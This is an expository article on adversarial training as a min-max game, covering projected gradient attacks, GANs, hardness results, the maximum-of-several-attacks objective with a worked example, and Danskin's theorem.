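# Training against an attacker who picks the best of several learning algorithms: the maximum-of-functions objective

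## What are the defender and the attacker each trying to do?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that it keeps working when somebody interferes with it. It is a game between two players. A defender chooses parameters $x$, usually the weights of a neural network. An attacker sees $x$ and then chooses $y$, which might be a small change to an image or the weights of a second network. The defender tries to make the loss $f(x,y)$ small, and the attacker tries to make it large. The theory of such zero-sum games goes back to John von Neumann's work of 1928. When neural networks are involved, the attacker usually cannot find the most damaging $y$. In practice, it runs one or more search procedures and keeps the $y$ that gives the largest loss. The defender therefore minimises the largest of several functions of $x$ instead of the true maximum over all $y$.

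### The order of moves

In its ideal form the defender's problem is

$$\min_x \max_y f(x,y).$$

For each $x$, the attacker chooses the $y$ that maximizes $f(x,y)$, so $\phi(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$ is the true worst case at $x$. The defender looks for the $x$ that minimizes $\phi(x)$.

The loss can depend on who moves first. Suppose it is $f(x,y)=\sin(x+y)$, where the defender picks $x$ to minimize it and the attacker picks $y$ to maximize it. If the defender moves first, the attacker can always pick $y$ so that $x+y=\pi/2$, and the loss is 1. If the attacker moves first, the defender can make the sum $-\pi/2$, and the loss is $-1$. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) uses this function to show that a Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone) need not exist. When the players move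 in sequence, a solution does exist whenever $f$ is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets.

Adversarial training is usually written as a game in which the defender chooses the weights first and the attacker then responds to them. Weights that beat an earlier attack therefore help the defender little, because the attacker can choose a new attack against them.

### An image classifier and a forger

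In the first standard example the defender trains a network to label images, and the attacker may alter each image slightly before the network sees it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the game in a form that became standard. With the letters changed to avoid a clash, it is

$$\min_x\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,c)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(x;\,u+\delta,\,c)\Big],$$

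where $u$ is an image, $c$ its correct label, $\ell$ the loss of the network with weights $x$, and $S$ the set of allowed changes $\delta$. The attacker's $y$ is the whole collection of changes, one for each image. A common choice of $S$ lets every pixel move by at most some $\varepsilon$, as a rough stand-in for "a person would still see the same picture". Without any defence the damage is severe. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network of Mądry and colleagues got 99.2% of test images right, and 6.4% after a simple attack with $\varepsilon=0.3$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

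Nobody attacks anybody in the second example, the generative adversarial network or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way of producing realistic images. The defender is a generator $G$, a network that turns random noise $z$ into a sample. The attacker is another network, the discriminator $D$, which receives a sample and outputs the probability that it is real. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The shared loss is

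$$f = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real } u}[\log D(u)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))],$$

which the discriminator pushes up by telling real from fake and the generator pushes down by fooling it. Here the attacker's "choice" is a full set of trained weights, so the attacker is itself a learner.

The GAN's inner maximum is also one of the few that can be solved by hand. If $D$ may be any function, the best discriminator against a fixed generator is $D^*(u)=p_{\text{data}}(u)/(p_{\text{data}}(u)+p_g(u))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the densities of real and generated samples. Substituting it back gives $\phi=-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The generator's true worst case is therefore lowest exactly when it reproduces the data distribution, and the best discriminator then outputs one half everywhere. Real networks have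 limited size, so the formula doesn't describe what either player can do in practice, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged.

### Slopes and shapes

Both players search using gradients. The gradient of a function lists its slope in each coordinate and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes a small step against the gradient, $x\leftarrow x-\eta\nabla f(x)$. On $x^2$ with step size $\eta=0.1$, it moves the point 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64. Gradient ascent adds the step instead, so on $-y^2$ it moves from the same start towards the maximum at 0. If the attacker has to stay inside an allowed set, a projection after each step replaces any point outside the set with the nearest point inside it. With the interval $[-0.3,0.3]$, 0.5 becomes 0.3.

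Gradient descent for one player and gradient ascent for the other, the obvious way to play the whole game, may not converge. On $f(x,y)=xy$, each simultaneous step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so the players spiral outwards.

How reliably following the slope leads to the best point depends on the function's shape. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. For a convex function such as $x^2$, any low point that descent reaches is the lowest. The function $(x^2-1)^2+x/2$ is nonconvex. It has two valleys, and descent from the right ends in the shallower one. A concave function is a convex function turned upside down, such as $-y^2$, which has a single peak. The function $y\sin y$ is nonconcave. For positive $y$, it has a series of peaks, each higher than the last, and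 ascent stops at a nearby one.

A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. For example, $3y$ is Lipschitz with constant 3, but $y^2$ is not Lipschitz on the whole line because it keeps getting steeper. A function is smooth, or gradient-Lipschitz, if its gradient is Lipschitz. So $y^2$ is smooth, since its gradient is $2y$, while $|y|$ is Lipschitz but not smooth, because its slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero. The slope of the ReLU, $\max(0,y)$, a standard building block of neural networks, also jumps at zero.

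### Adversarial training with projected gradient ascent

Early attacks on image classifiers took a single step. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the slope. Mądry and colleagues repeated smaller steps of the same kind:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(x;u+\delta,c))\big),$$

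with $\Pi_S$ the projection onto the allowed set and a random starting point inside it. (The literature usually says projected gradient *descent*, PGD, because the attacker descends on the negative of the loss.) Training then alternates. The attack runs on a batch of images with the weights frozen, the defender takes one descent step on the weights using the altered images, and the next batch comes up.

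For MNIST, the training attack took 40 steps of size 0.01, enough to travel from the original image to the edge of the $\varepsilon=0.3$ box. The trained network classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly and 93.2% of images altered by the same attack. Running the attack from twenty random starts lowered accuracy to 90.4%, and taking 100 steps from each start lowered it to 89.3%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the training attack took 7 steps. Accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% against the 7-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. The further drops in accuracy under stronger attacks are modest, but they show that on some images the training attack stopped short of the maximum.

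Training against too weak an attack can do much worse than that. For large $\varepsilon$, networks trained only on one-step examples overfitted to them and showed no robustness against the multi-step attack.

To test whether the 40-step attack came close to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do significantly better, but conceded that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. The experiment is weak evidence against such peaks, because a search that follows gradients is poor at finding peaks that gradients do not lead to.

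### Why the exact maximum is out of reach

Solving the attacker's problem exactly is NP-hard in general. A fast algorithm for it (one whose running time grows polynomially with the problem's size) would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Whether such algorithms exist is the open P versus NP question, and few computer scientists expect that they do.

A short construction in Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the hardness comes from. Start with a graph, meaning a set of points with edges joining some of them. Give each point $i$ a number $y_i$ between 0 and 1, and let the attacker maximise

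$$\sum_{\text{edges } ij} |y_i-y_j|.$$

Each term $|y_i-y_j|$ is the sum of two ReLUs, so a network with one hidden layer computes the whole expression. The expression is convex in each $y_i$ when the others are fixed, so moving $y_i$ to at least one of its endpoints, 0 or 1, doesn't lower the value. Some maximizer therefore has only zeros and ones. It splits the points into two groups, and its value is the number of edges between them. Finding the split with the most such edges is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. Replacing $|y_i-y_j|$ with its square gives a smooth function with the same maximum, so the hardness doesn't come from the corners of the absolute value.

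The eight corners and twelve edges of a cube form a graph on which gradient ascent can get stuck below the maximum. Suppose each corner is assigned a zero or a one so that the two ends of every vertical edge agree and the two ends of every horizontal edge differ. The value is 8, and any small movement lowers it because each corner differs from two neighbours and agrees with only one. Gradient ascent that reaches this assignment stays there, even though a checkerboard assignment has value 12.

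For the image classifier, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Such a network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space, so one can find its maximum by checking every piece. With $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and $n$ neurons per hidden layer, there may be on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ pieces. Under a standard conjecture about exponential running times, Froese and colleagues proved that this enumeration is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

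These are all worst-case results, so they might depend on unusually precise alignments of the weights. Soltanalian added a little random noise to every weight and proved, again under a standard assumption, that some networks are still hard to check exactly. The theorem does not imply that the networks people train are typically hard to check.

To make the attacker's problem tractable, Sinha and colleagues replaced the hard limit on perturbations with a penalty for moving away from the original image. If the loss is smooth in the image and the penalty is strong enough, the penalty's curvature outweighs any upward curvature in the loss. The attacker's problem is then concave, so gradient ascent solves it. However, the guarantee covers only small to moderate perturbations, and the network needs smooth activations instead of ReLUs.

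The defender's difficulties follow the same pattern. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, counted how many evaluations of $f$ and its gradient an algorithm needs. If $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, the algorithm can find the global solution with a modest number of evaluations, and the order of moves doesn't matter. If $f$ is nonconvex in $x$ but still concave in $y$, it can find a local solution with a polynomial number. If $f$ is nonconvex in $x$ and nonconcave in $y$, they proved that it can need exponentially many even to find an approximate stationary point, a pair at which neither player can gain noticeably from a small step. Neural networks normally fall into this last class.

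### What attackers run instead

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that training the discriminator to completion after each change to the generator would be "computationally prohibitive" and would cause overfitting on a finite dataset. They instead trained it for $k$ steps per generator step, and used $k=1$ in their experiments. A later variant changed the loss so that the discriminator, renamed the critic, keeps providing useful gradients as it improves, and *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) argues for training it "till optimality". In practice, five steps became the usual choice, and a physics paper, *Generative modelling powered by room-temperature polariton condensates* (2026), still gives five critic updates per generator update as standard for this family of models.

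Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, built their theory on these habits. They report that the attacker usually runs for around 5 steps in GAN training and 40 in adversarial training (the second figure fits the MNIST experiment above; the CIFAR-10 experiment used 7). Such an attacker is a procedure $A$ that takes the defender's $x$ and returns a reply $A(x)$. The defender's loss is then $f(x,A(x))$, which the defender can compute, unlike $\phi(x)$. This loss can never exceed $\phi(x)$, because $A(x)$ is only one of the replies over which $\phi$ takes the maximum. But a low value doesn't rule out a higher loss from a reply that $A$ fails to find, which is one reason Fiez and colleagues let the attacker run several procedures and choose freely among their results.

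Freund, Kearns and colleagues had already studied opponents with limited computing power in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (1995). In their two-player repeated games, the opponent might be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. A player can sometimes do far better than the minimax value against such an opponent, so they measured success by the best payoff available against that particular opponent. Mądry and colleagues instead made a comparison with cryptography, which assumes an attacker limited to polynomial time. That assumption is much safer to rely on because it covers every fast algorithm, including those nobody has written yet. Training against 40 steps of ascent covers only that attack, and an attacker who studies the finished network can try something else.

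## Why does an attacker's choice among several algorithms produce a maximum of functions?

If an attacker has only one search procedure $A$, the defender faces the loss $f(x,A(x))$. Real attackers usually try several. For example, someone trying to fool an image classifier can run gradient ascent with two different step sizes, restart it from random points, try a search that uses no gradients, and keep the altered image that produces the highest loss. Fiez and colleagues model these options as a toolkit, a finite list of attack algorithms $A_1,\dots,A_k$ from which the attacker keeps the best result.

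### From a list of algorithms to one objective

Suppose for now that none of the algorithms uses randomness. Once the defender has fixed $x$, algorithm $A_i$ returns one reply, $A_i(x)$, and that reply causes the loss

$$g_i(x)=f(x,A_i(x)).$$

The variable $y$ has dropped out, because $x$ determines the reply. The attacker has $k$ numbers to compare and keeps the largest, so the defender's loss is

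$$g(x)=\max_{1\le i\le k} g_i(x)=\max_{1\le i\le k} f(x,A_i(x)).$$

This is the toolkit objective, and the defender trains by minimising it.

The maximum arises because the attacker chooses an algorithm after seeing $x$, and so gets the largest $g_i(x)$. If the attacker had to commit to $A_3$ before seeing $x$, the defender would face only $g_3$. If the attacker drew an algorithm at random with fixed probabilities $p_i$, the defender would face the average $\sum_i p_i g_i(x)$. The best algorithm for the attacker can change with $x$, and where it does, the slope of $g$ usually jumps, forming a kink.

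Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, explain the appeal of the maximum by rewriting the problem with one extra variable $t$:

$$\min_{x,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(x)\le t\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,k.$$

In this form, the defender seeks the lowest upper bound on the loss that holds for every listed algorithm. The average loss is not such a bound, because losses of 0 and 10 have the same average as two losses of 5.

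Computing $g$ requires running $k$ attacks at every training step, even though only the one with the largest loss is used for training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, considered 21 kinds of image attack, from bounded pixel noise to simulated fog and snow. They judged that running all of them at each step would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and proposed sampling one attack per step instead. This takes much less computation but no longer evaluates $g$, because the result of one attack doesn't show which of the 21 would have produced the largest loss.

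### Weights in place of a choice

There is a second way to write the same objective. Let $\Delta_k$ be the simplex, the set of all lists $\lambda=(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k)$ of nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Then

$$\max_{1\le i\le k} g_i(x)=\max_{\lambda\in\Delta_k}\sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i\,g_i(x).$$

The proof takes two steps. For any weights in the simplex,

$$\sum_i\lambda_i g_i(x)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,g(x)=g(x),$$

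because each $g_i(x)$ is at most $g(x)$ and the weights add up to 1. So no weighting beats the largest loss. Putting all the weight on a winning algorithm gives exactly $g(x)$, so some weighting attains it. With losses 2, 5 and 3, for example, the weights $(0.2,0.5,0.3)$ give 3.8, and $(0,1,0)$ gives 5.

The attacker originally chose $y$, which may stand for thousands of pixel changes per image, and $f$ can have many peaks as a function of $y$. The attacker now chooses $\lambda$, a list of $k$ weights, and the weighted sum is linear in $\lambda$. A linear function is concave, so ascent over the weights cannot get stuck at an inferior peak. This moves the problem from the nonconvex-nonconcave class, where finding even an approximate stationary point can take exponentially many evaluations, to the nonconvex-concave class. Fiez and colleagues make this change so that they can use existing methods,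 which also need $f$ and the algorithms to be smooth. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) lists minimising a maximum of smooth functions among the nonconvex-concave problems and calls that class "by now quite well understood".

The hard search over $y$ remains, but it now happens inside the algorithms $A_i$, which run for a limited time and return whatever they have reached. The attacker then only has to compare $k$ numbers. The defender therefore replaces an intractable maximum over $y$ with a tractable maximum over these $k$ numbers, which may be smaller.

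The weights also average *losses*. Averaging the replies instead can produce a stronger attack. For example, if $f=1-y^2$ and two algorithms return $-1$ and $1$, both replies give a loss of 0, so every weighting gives 0, but the midpoint $y=0$ gives a loss of 1. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied attackers who blend perturbations in this way. They proved that, against a linear classifier, blending two kinds of $\ell_p$ noise (pixel changes whose total size the attacker must keep below a limit) is no stronger than picking the better kind for each image. Blending pixel noise with small rotations and shifts was stronger for a family of linear classifiers on a simple synthetic data distribution. A defender who expects blended attacks has to include the blend in the toolkit as a separate algorithm.

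In practice the winner-takes-all weights can make training unstable, because a tiny change in $x$ can move all the weight from one algorithm to another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\lambda-\tfrac1k\mathbf 1\|^2$ for moving away from equal weights. With two algorithms the best weight on $A_1$ has a simple formula,

$$\lambda_1=\frac12+\frac{g_1(x)-g_2(x)}{2\gamma},$$

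cut off at 0 and 1. If one loss exceeds the other by $\gamma$ or more, the larger one gets all the weight, and closer losses share it. A small $\gamma$ recovers the maximum and a very large one gives the plain average, so the two training objectives are the ends of one scale.

### The true worst case is never lower

As with a single algorithm, no $g_i(x)$ can exceed the true worst case $\phi(x)$, so the largest of them cannot either:

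$$g(x)\le\phi(x).$$

The objective $g(x)$ equals the true worst case $\phi(x)$ exactly when some algorithm in the toolkit returns a most damaging $y$. Adding an algorithm $A_{k+1}$ replaces $g(x)$ with the larger of $g(x)$ and $g_{k+1}(x)$, so at every $x$ the objective either moves closer to the true worst case or stays the same. Because $g(x)$ never exceeds $\phi(x)$, the lowest value of $g$ that training can reach is at most the lowest achievable value of $\phi$.

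*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that the loss under a particular attack underestimates the true adversarial loss, which makes a model look safer to its defender than it is. More data does not correct this bias. In ordinary testing, by contrast, the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and more data makes it more accurate. The paper calls the gap between the true adversarial loss and the loss under a given attack the model's *obscurity* to that attack. For one ImageNet defence, accuracy fell from 75% under its original style of evaluation to 0% under a stronger attack.

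Usually nobody can compute the gap. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, had this problem even in a setting that looks favourable. They trained vision models on scenes drawn by a program with between 13 and 69 adjustable parameters, such as lighting, layout and pose. Any parameter setting yields an image and its correct label, so a search can try any scene the program can draw. Random sampling would eventually approach the largest error, but the expected number of samples may be arbitrarily large, and Nugent and Deng could not tell whether a search had converged. They therefore defined an "evaluation worst case", the largest error found by a fixed search procedure, and limited their claims to it. Their strongest search used 150 million queries in total, and its result is still a lower bound on the largest error.

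### A worked example

The whole construction fits into one dimension. Let the defender choose $x$ between 0 and 1, let the attacker choose $y$ between $-2$ and 2, and let the loss be $f(x,y)=(x-y)^2$. The attacker wants to be far from $x$. The farthest allowed point is $y=-2$, at distance $x+2$, so the true worst case is $\phi(x)=(x+2)^2$. (If $x$ could also be negative, it would be $(|x|+2)^2$.)

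The toolkit has two algorithms. $A_1$ takes one step of gradient ascent of size $1/2$ from $y=1$. The slope of $f$ in $y$ is $2(y-x)$, which is $2(1-x)$ at the start, so the step ends at

$$A_1(x)=1+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=2-x.$$

The resulting loss is $g_1(x)=(x-(2-x))^2=4(x-1)^2$. Algorithm $A_2$ always returns $-1$, so its loss is $g_2(x)=(x+1)^2$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $g_1$ falls from 4 to 0 and $g_2$ rises from 1 to 4. They cross where $2(1-x)=x+1$, at $x=1/3$.

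A defender who trains on $A_1$ alone minimises $g_1$ and ends at $x=1$. Training on the average of $g_1$ and $g_2$ ends at $x=0.6$, where $8(x-1)+2(x+1)=0$. Training on the maximum ends at the crossing of $g_1$ and $g_2$.

| The defender minimises | $x$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | Toolkit objective $g$ | True worst case $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ alone | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| the average | 0.6 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 6.76 |
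| the maximum | 1/3 | 16/9 | 16/9 | 16/9 ≈ 1.78 | 49/9 ≈ 5.44 |
| the true worst case | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Training on the maximum is the right choice against this toolkit. Minimising the average leaves a loss of 2.56 under $A_2$ because the small loss under $A_1$ offsets it. The average also uses the wrong weights. Minimising a weighted sum with weight $1/3$ on $A_1$ and $2/3$ on $A_2$ gives $x=1/3$ and the value $16/9$, the same result as minimising the maximum. Nobody would know those weights beforehand, but maximising over $\lambda$ finds them as part of solving the problem.

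The last row shows a problem with minimising $g$. At $x=0$, $A_1$ returns 2, and no reply does more damage, so the toolkit objective equals the true worst case. But a defender who minimises $g$ moves from this point to $x=1/3$. There $A_1$ takes a shorter step that ends at $5/3$, and neither algorithm returns $-2$. As a result, $g$ drops from 4 to 1.78 while $\phi$ rises from 4 to 5.44. The gap $\phi-g$, which Uesato and colleagues call obscurity, grows from zero to $11/3$. Part of the drop in $g$ comes from moving to a point where the listed attacks work badly.

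A larger toolkit doesn't guarantee a better defence either. With $A_2$ alone, the defender would minimise $(x+1)^2$ and choose $x=0$, which happens to be the best possible point. Adding $A_1$ brings $g$ closer to $\phi$ for $x$ below $1/3$ and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, but moves the defender to a point with a higher true worst case. This can happen because the inequality compares the two functions at the same $x$ and does not rank their minimisers.

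Better replies would have fixed the example. If the two algorithms always returned $-2$ and $2$, the toolkit objective would be the larger of $(x+2)^2$ and $(x-2)^2$, which is the true worst case for every $x$. Maheshwari, Pimpalkhare and Chatterjee (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *EXOTIC*. Suppose $x$ has $d$ coordinates, $f$ is convex in $x$ for every $y$, and some continuity and growth conditions hold. Then some $d+1$ fixed replies give a toolkit objective with the same minimum value as $\phi$. Even in this convex case, finding the replies is itself a nonconcave maximisation, and a minimiser of the toolkit objective may not minimise $\phi$. For $f=xy$ on the unit square, repeating the reply $y=0$ gives an objective that is 0 for every $x$. That is the correct minimum value, but a defender who settles on $x=1/2$ has a true worst case of $1/2$.

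The example is also easier than practice because $g_1$ and $g_2$ are both convex on the defender's interval. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so $g$ has no local minimum worse than its global one where descent could end. A neural network's loss is nonconvex in the weights for any fixed attack, so $g$ is normally nonconvex even with a single algorithm on the list. Replies that change with $x$ can also make $g$ nonconvex, even when the loss is convex in $x$ for every fixed reply $y$, as $(x-y)^2$ is. If the defender could choose a negative $x$, projection would hold $A_1$'s reply at 2, and the slope of $g_1$ would fall from $-4$ to $-8$ as $x$ rises through 0. A convex function's slope never decreases, so $g_1$ would not be convex on this larger interval.

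### One choice per image or one for the whole data set

So far the loss has been a single number, but in training it is usually an average over many images, and often over an attack's random starting points too. The defender therefore has to decide whether to take the maximum over attacks before or after averaging. Suppose there are two images and two attacks. Attack 1 causes a loss of 1 on the first image and 0 on the second, and attack 2 does the reverse. If the attacker can pick the better attack for each image, the loss is 1 on both, so the *mean of maxima* is 1. If the attacker must use the same attack on both images, the average loss is 0.5 with either attack, so the *maximum of means* is 0.5.

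The mean of maxima is always at least as large as the maximum of means. On each image, any one attack's loss is at most the largest loss across attacks, so its average loss over all images is at most the mean of maxima. This includes the attack with the highest average. The two quantities are equal when one attack is at least as good as the others on every image. If losses cannot be negative, the mean of maxima is at most $k$ times the maximum of means, and the two-image example reaches that limit.

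Choosing between the maximum of means and the mean of maxima can change which model looks better. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.6 on both images under both attacks. The first model is better by the maximum of means (0.5 against 0.6) but much worse by the mean of maxima (1 against 0.6). The mean of maxima is the relevant number for an attacker who sees each image before altering it, and Tramèr and Boneh call it the more natural measure from a security perspective. Their "max" training strategy runs every attack on each image and trains on the strongest result for that image.

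How much an attacker gains from having several algorithms depends on the defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of projected gradient ascent that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one is a random search without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds on it. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best single attack left 44.28% of images correctly classified and the combination left 44.04%, so the other attacks broke few images that the best one missed. For another CIFAR-10 defence, the figures were 29.10% and 26.93%, so the other attacks broke a further 2.17% of the test images.

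Random seeds raise the same issue. When the algorithms are random, Fiez and colleagues define the objective as

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{1\le i\le k} f\big(x,A_i(x,z_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are independent seeds that fix such things as the starting point. The attacker sees the $k$ results before choosing, so this is a mean of maxima over seeds. It also allows the same algorithm to appear several times with different seeds. Suppose an attack causes a loss of 1 in 30% of runs and 0 otherwise. The best of five runs has an expected loss of $1-0.7^5\approx0.83$. With the maximum outside the expectation, the value would stay at 0.3 however many copies the list held, and restarts would appear worthless. They plainly aren't, since restarts did lower the accuracy of the MNIST network described earlier.

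The formula averages over seeds only. If $f$ is an average over a data set, the attacker picks one algorithm for all the images. Letting it choose per image requires applying the formula to each image separately. For the true worst case, the joint and per-image choices give the same result. Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, write adversarial training as one joint maximum of the average loss over all the perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$. Each $\delta_j$ affects only its own image, so the joint maximum splits into $n$ separate ones. The same is true of a toolkit that contains every possible assignment of algorithms to images. With four attacks and 10,000 images there are $4^{10{,}000}$ assignments, but 40,000 attack results, one for each attack on each image, are enough to find the best one.

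Some problems do call for the maximum of means. A GAN's discriminator is a single network that has to judge all the samples, so its designer cannot pick a new one for each image. In group distributionally robust optimisation, which *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* and several other works study, there is no attacker at all. The data fall into groups $\mathcal X_1,\dots,\mathcal X_G$, and the model should do well on the group where it does worst. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) gives the objective for a finite data set, here with $x$ for the model and $u$ for a data point:

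$$\min_x\max_{1\le j\le G}\frac1{|\mathcal X_j|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal X_j}f_x(u).$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) derives this form from the simplex identity. It considers every possible mixture of the groups and shows that the worst mixture consists of a single group. Here the weights $\lambda$ are the shares of each group in the population on which the model will be used. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) uses the same argument for training with privacy protection.

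Nugent and Deng drop the average and search for the worst case over both scenes and changes to them, so a single bad scene sets the value. Uesato and colleagues treat the usual adversarial loss, which averages over images and maximises only near each one, as a more tractable substitute for this stricter quantity. The usual loss is a lower bound on the stricter quantity, and a toolkit's result is a lower bound on the usual loss.

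## Why can a step against the current worst attack make the worst case worse?

A defender who trains on the toolkit objective can run every attack on the list, find the one that causes the largest loss, and take a gradient step that lowers that loss. This reduces the maximum loss as long as one attack is clearly the worst and the step is short enough. When two attacks tie for worst, a step that weakens one can strengthen the other, which raises the maximum.

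### Two attacks that tie

Suppose the defender has two parameters, $x=(x_1,x_2)$, and two attacks cause the losses

$$g_1(x)=x_1+2x_2,\qquad g_2(x)=x_1-2x_2.$$

The toolkit objective is the larger of the two, $g(x)=x_1+2|x_2|$. The attacks tie on the line $x_2=0$, where $g$ has a kink. The gradients on either side are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$.

At the origin, both losses are 0. A step of size $\eta$ against the first gradient leads to $(-\eta,-2\eta)$, where $g_1=-5\eta$ and $g_2=3\eta$. The worst case $g$ has therefore risen from 0 to $3\eta$, and it rises however small the step is. A step along $(-1,0)$ would lower both losses at rate 1, but the defender misses this direction by looking at only one attack.

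A small step against the gradient $a$ of one loss changes a tied loss with gradient $b$ at rate $-\langle a,b\rangle$, so the tied loss rises whenever the two gradients form an obtuse angle. Here $\langle a,b\rangle=1-4=-3$, so it rises. With a single parameter, an obtuse angle means the slopes have opposite signs, and then the tie is already a local minimum, as at $x=1/3$ in the earlier example. At least two parameters are needed for the step to raise the worst case at a tie that the defender could still improve on.

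Training will hardly ever land on an exact tie, but a step can jump across one. With $\eta=0.1$, a step from $(0,0.05)$, where $g_1$ is the larger loss at 0.1, leads to $(-0.1,-0.15)$, where $g_2$ is 0.2. The worst case rises in this way from any start within 0.075 of the line $x_2=0$. Shorter steps make this band narrower.

At a tie, subgradients replace the gradient. For a maximum of smooth functions, they are the weighted averages of the tied functions' gradients, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In the example, they form the segment from $(1,-2)$ to $(1,2)$. Where there is no tie, the only subgradient is the ordinary gradient. A point is stationary if the zero vector is one of its subgradients.

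The shortest vector on the segment is $(1,0)$, and a step against it lowers both losses. In general, if $v$ is the shortest subgradient, then every other subgradient $u$ satisfies $\langle u,v\rangle\ge\|v\|^2$, because otherwise a small move from $v$ towards $u$ would give a shorter subgradient. A small step against $v$ therefore lowers every tied loss at rate $\|v\|^2$ or faster, unless $v$ is zero, in which case the point is stationary.

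### Danskin's theorem and a wrong corollary

The true worst case $\phi(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$ is also a maximum of functions, one for each reply $y$, so it has the same problem. The standard tool for its slopes is Danskin's theorem, which dates from the 1960s. Suppose the attacker chooses $y$ from a closed, bounded set, $f$ is continuous, and the gradient of $f$ in $x$ exists and varies continuously with $x$ and $y$. Write $Y^*(x)$ for the set of replies that attain the maximum at $x$. Then $\phi$ has a slope in every direction $d$, namely

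$$\phi'(x;d)=\lim_{t\to0^+}\frac{\phi(x+td)-\phi(x)}{t}=\max_{y\in Y^*(x)}\langle d,\nabla_x f(x,y)\rangle.$$

If only one reply $y^*$ attains the maximum, $\phi$ is differentiable at $x$ and its gradient is $\nabla_x f(x,y^*)$. The defender can therefore hold $y^*$ fixed when computing the gradient, even though the best reply may change with $x$. The gradients match because $f(\cdot,y^*)$ equals $\phi$ at $x$ and never exceeds it, so the two smooth graphs must have the same slope there.

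This is the usual justification for the defender's step in adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states the theorem as a plain equality between the two gradients and notes that it does not strictly apply, because the attack solves the inner problem only approximately. The equality also requires a unique maximiser.

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion. They took any reply $\bar y$ that attains the maximum, wrote $h=\nabla_x f(x,\bar y)$ for its gradient, and stated as a corollary that $-h$ is a descent direction for $\phi$ whenever $h$ is not zero. No uniqueness was required. Their proof applies Danskin's formula in the direction $+h$:

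$$\phi'(x;h)=\max_{y\in Y^*(x)}\langle h,\nabla_x f(x,y)\rangle\ \ge\ \langle h,h\rangle=\|h\|^2>0.$$

So $\phi$ rises along $h$, and they concluded that it falls along $-h$, which would follow if $\phi$ were differentiable. But the slope in Danskin's theorem is one-sided, and at a kink a function can rise in two opposite directions. In the example above, $g$ rises at rate 5 along $(1,2)$ and at rate 3 along $(-1,-2)$. For $-h$, the formula includes the term $-\|h\|^2$ from $\bar y$, but another tied reply may contribute a positive term, which makes the maximum positive.

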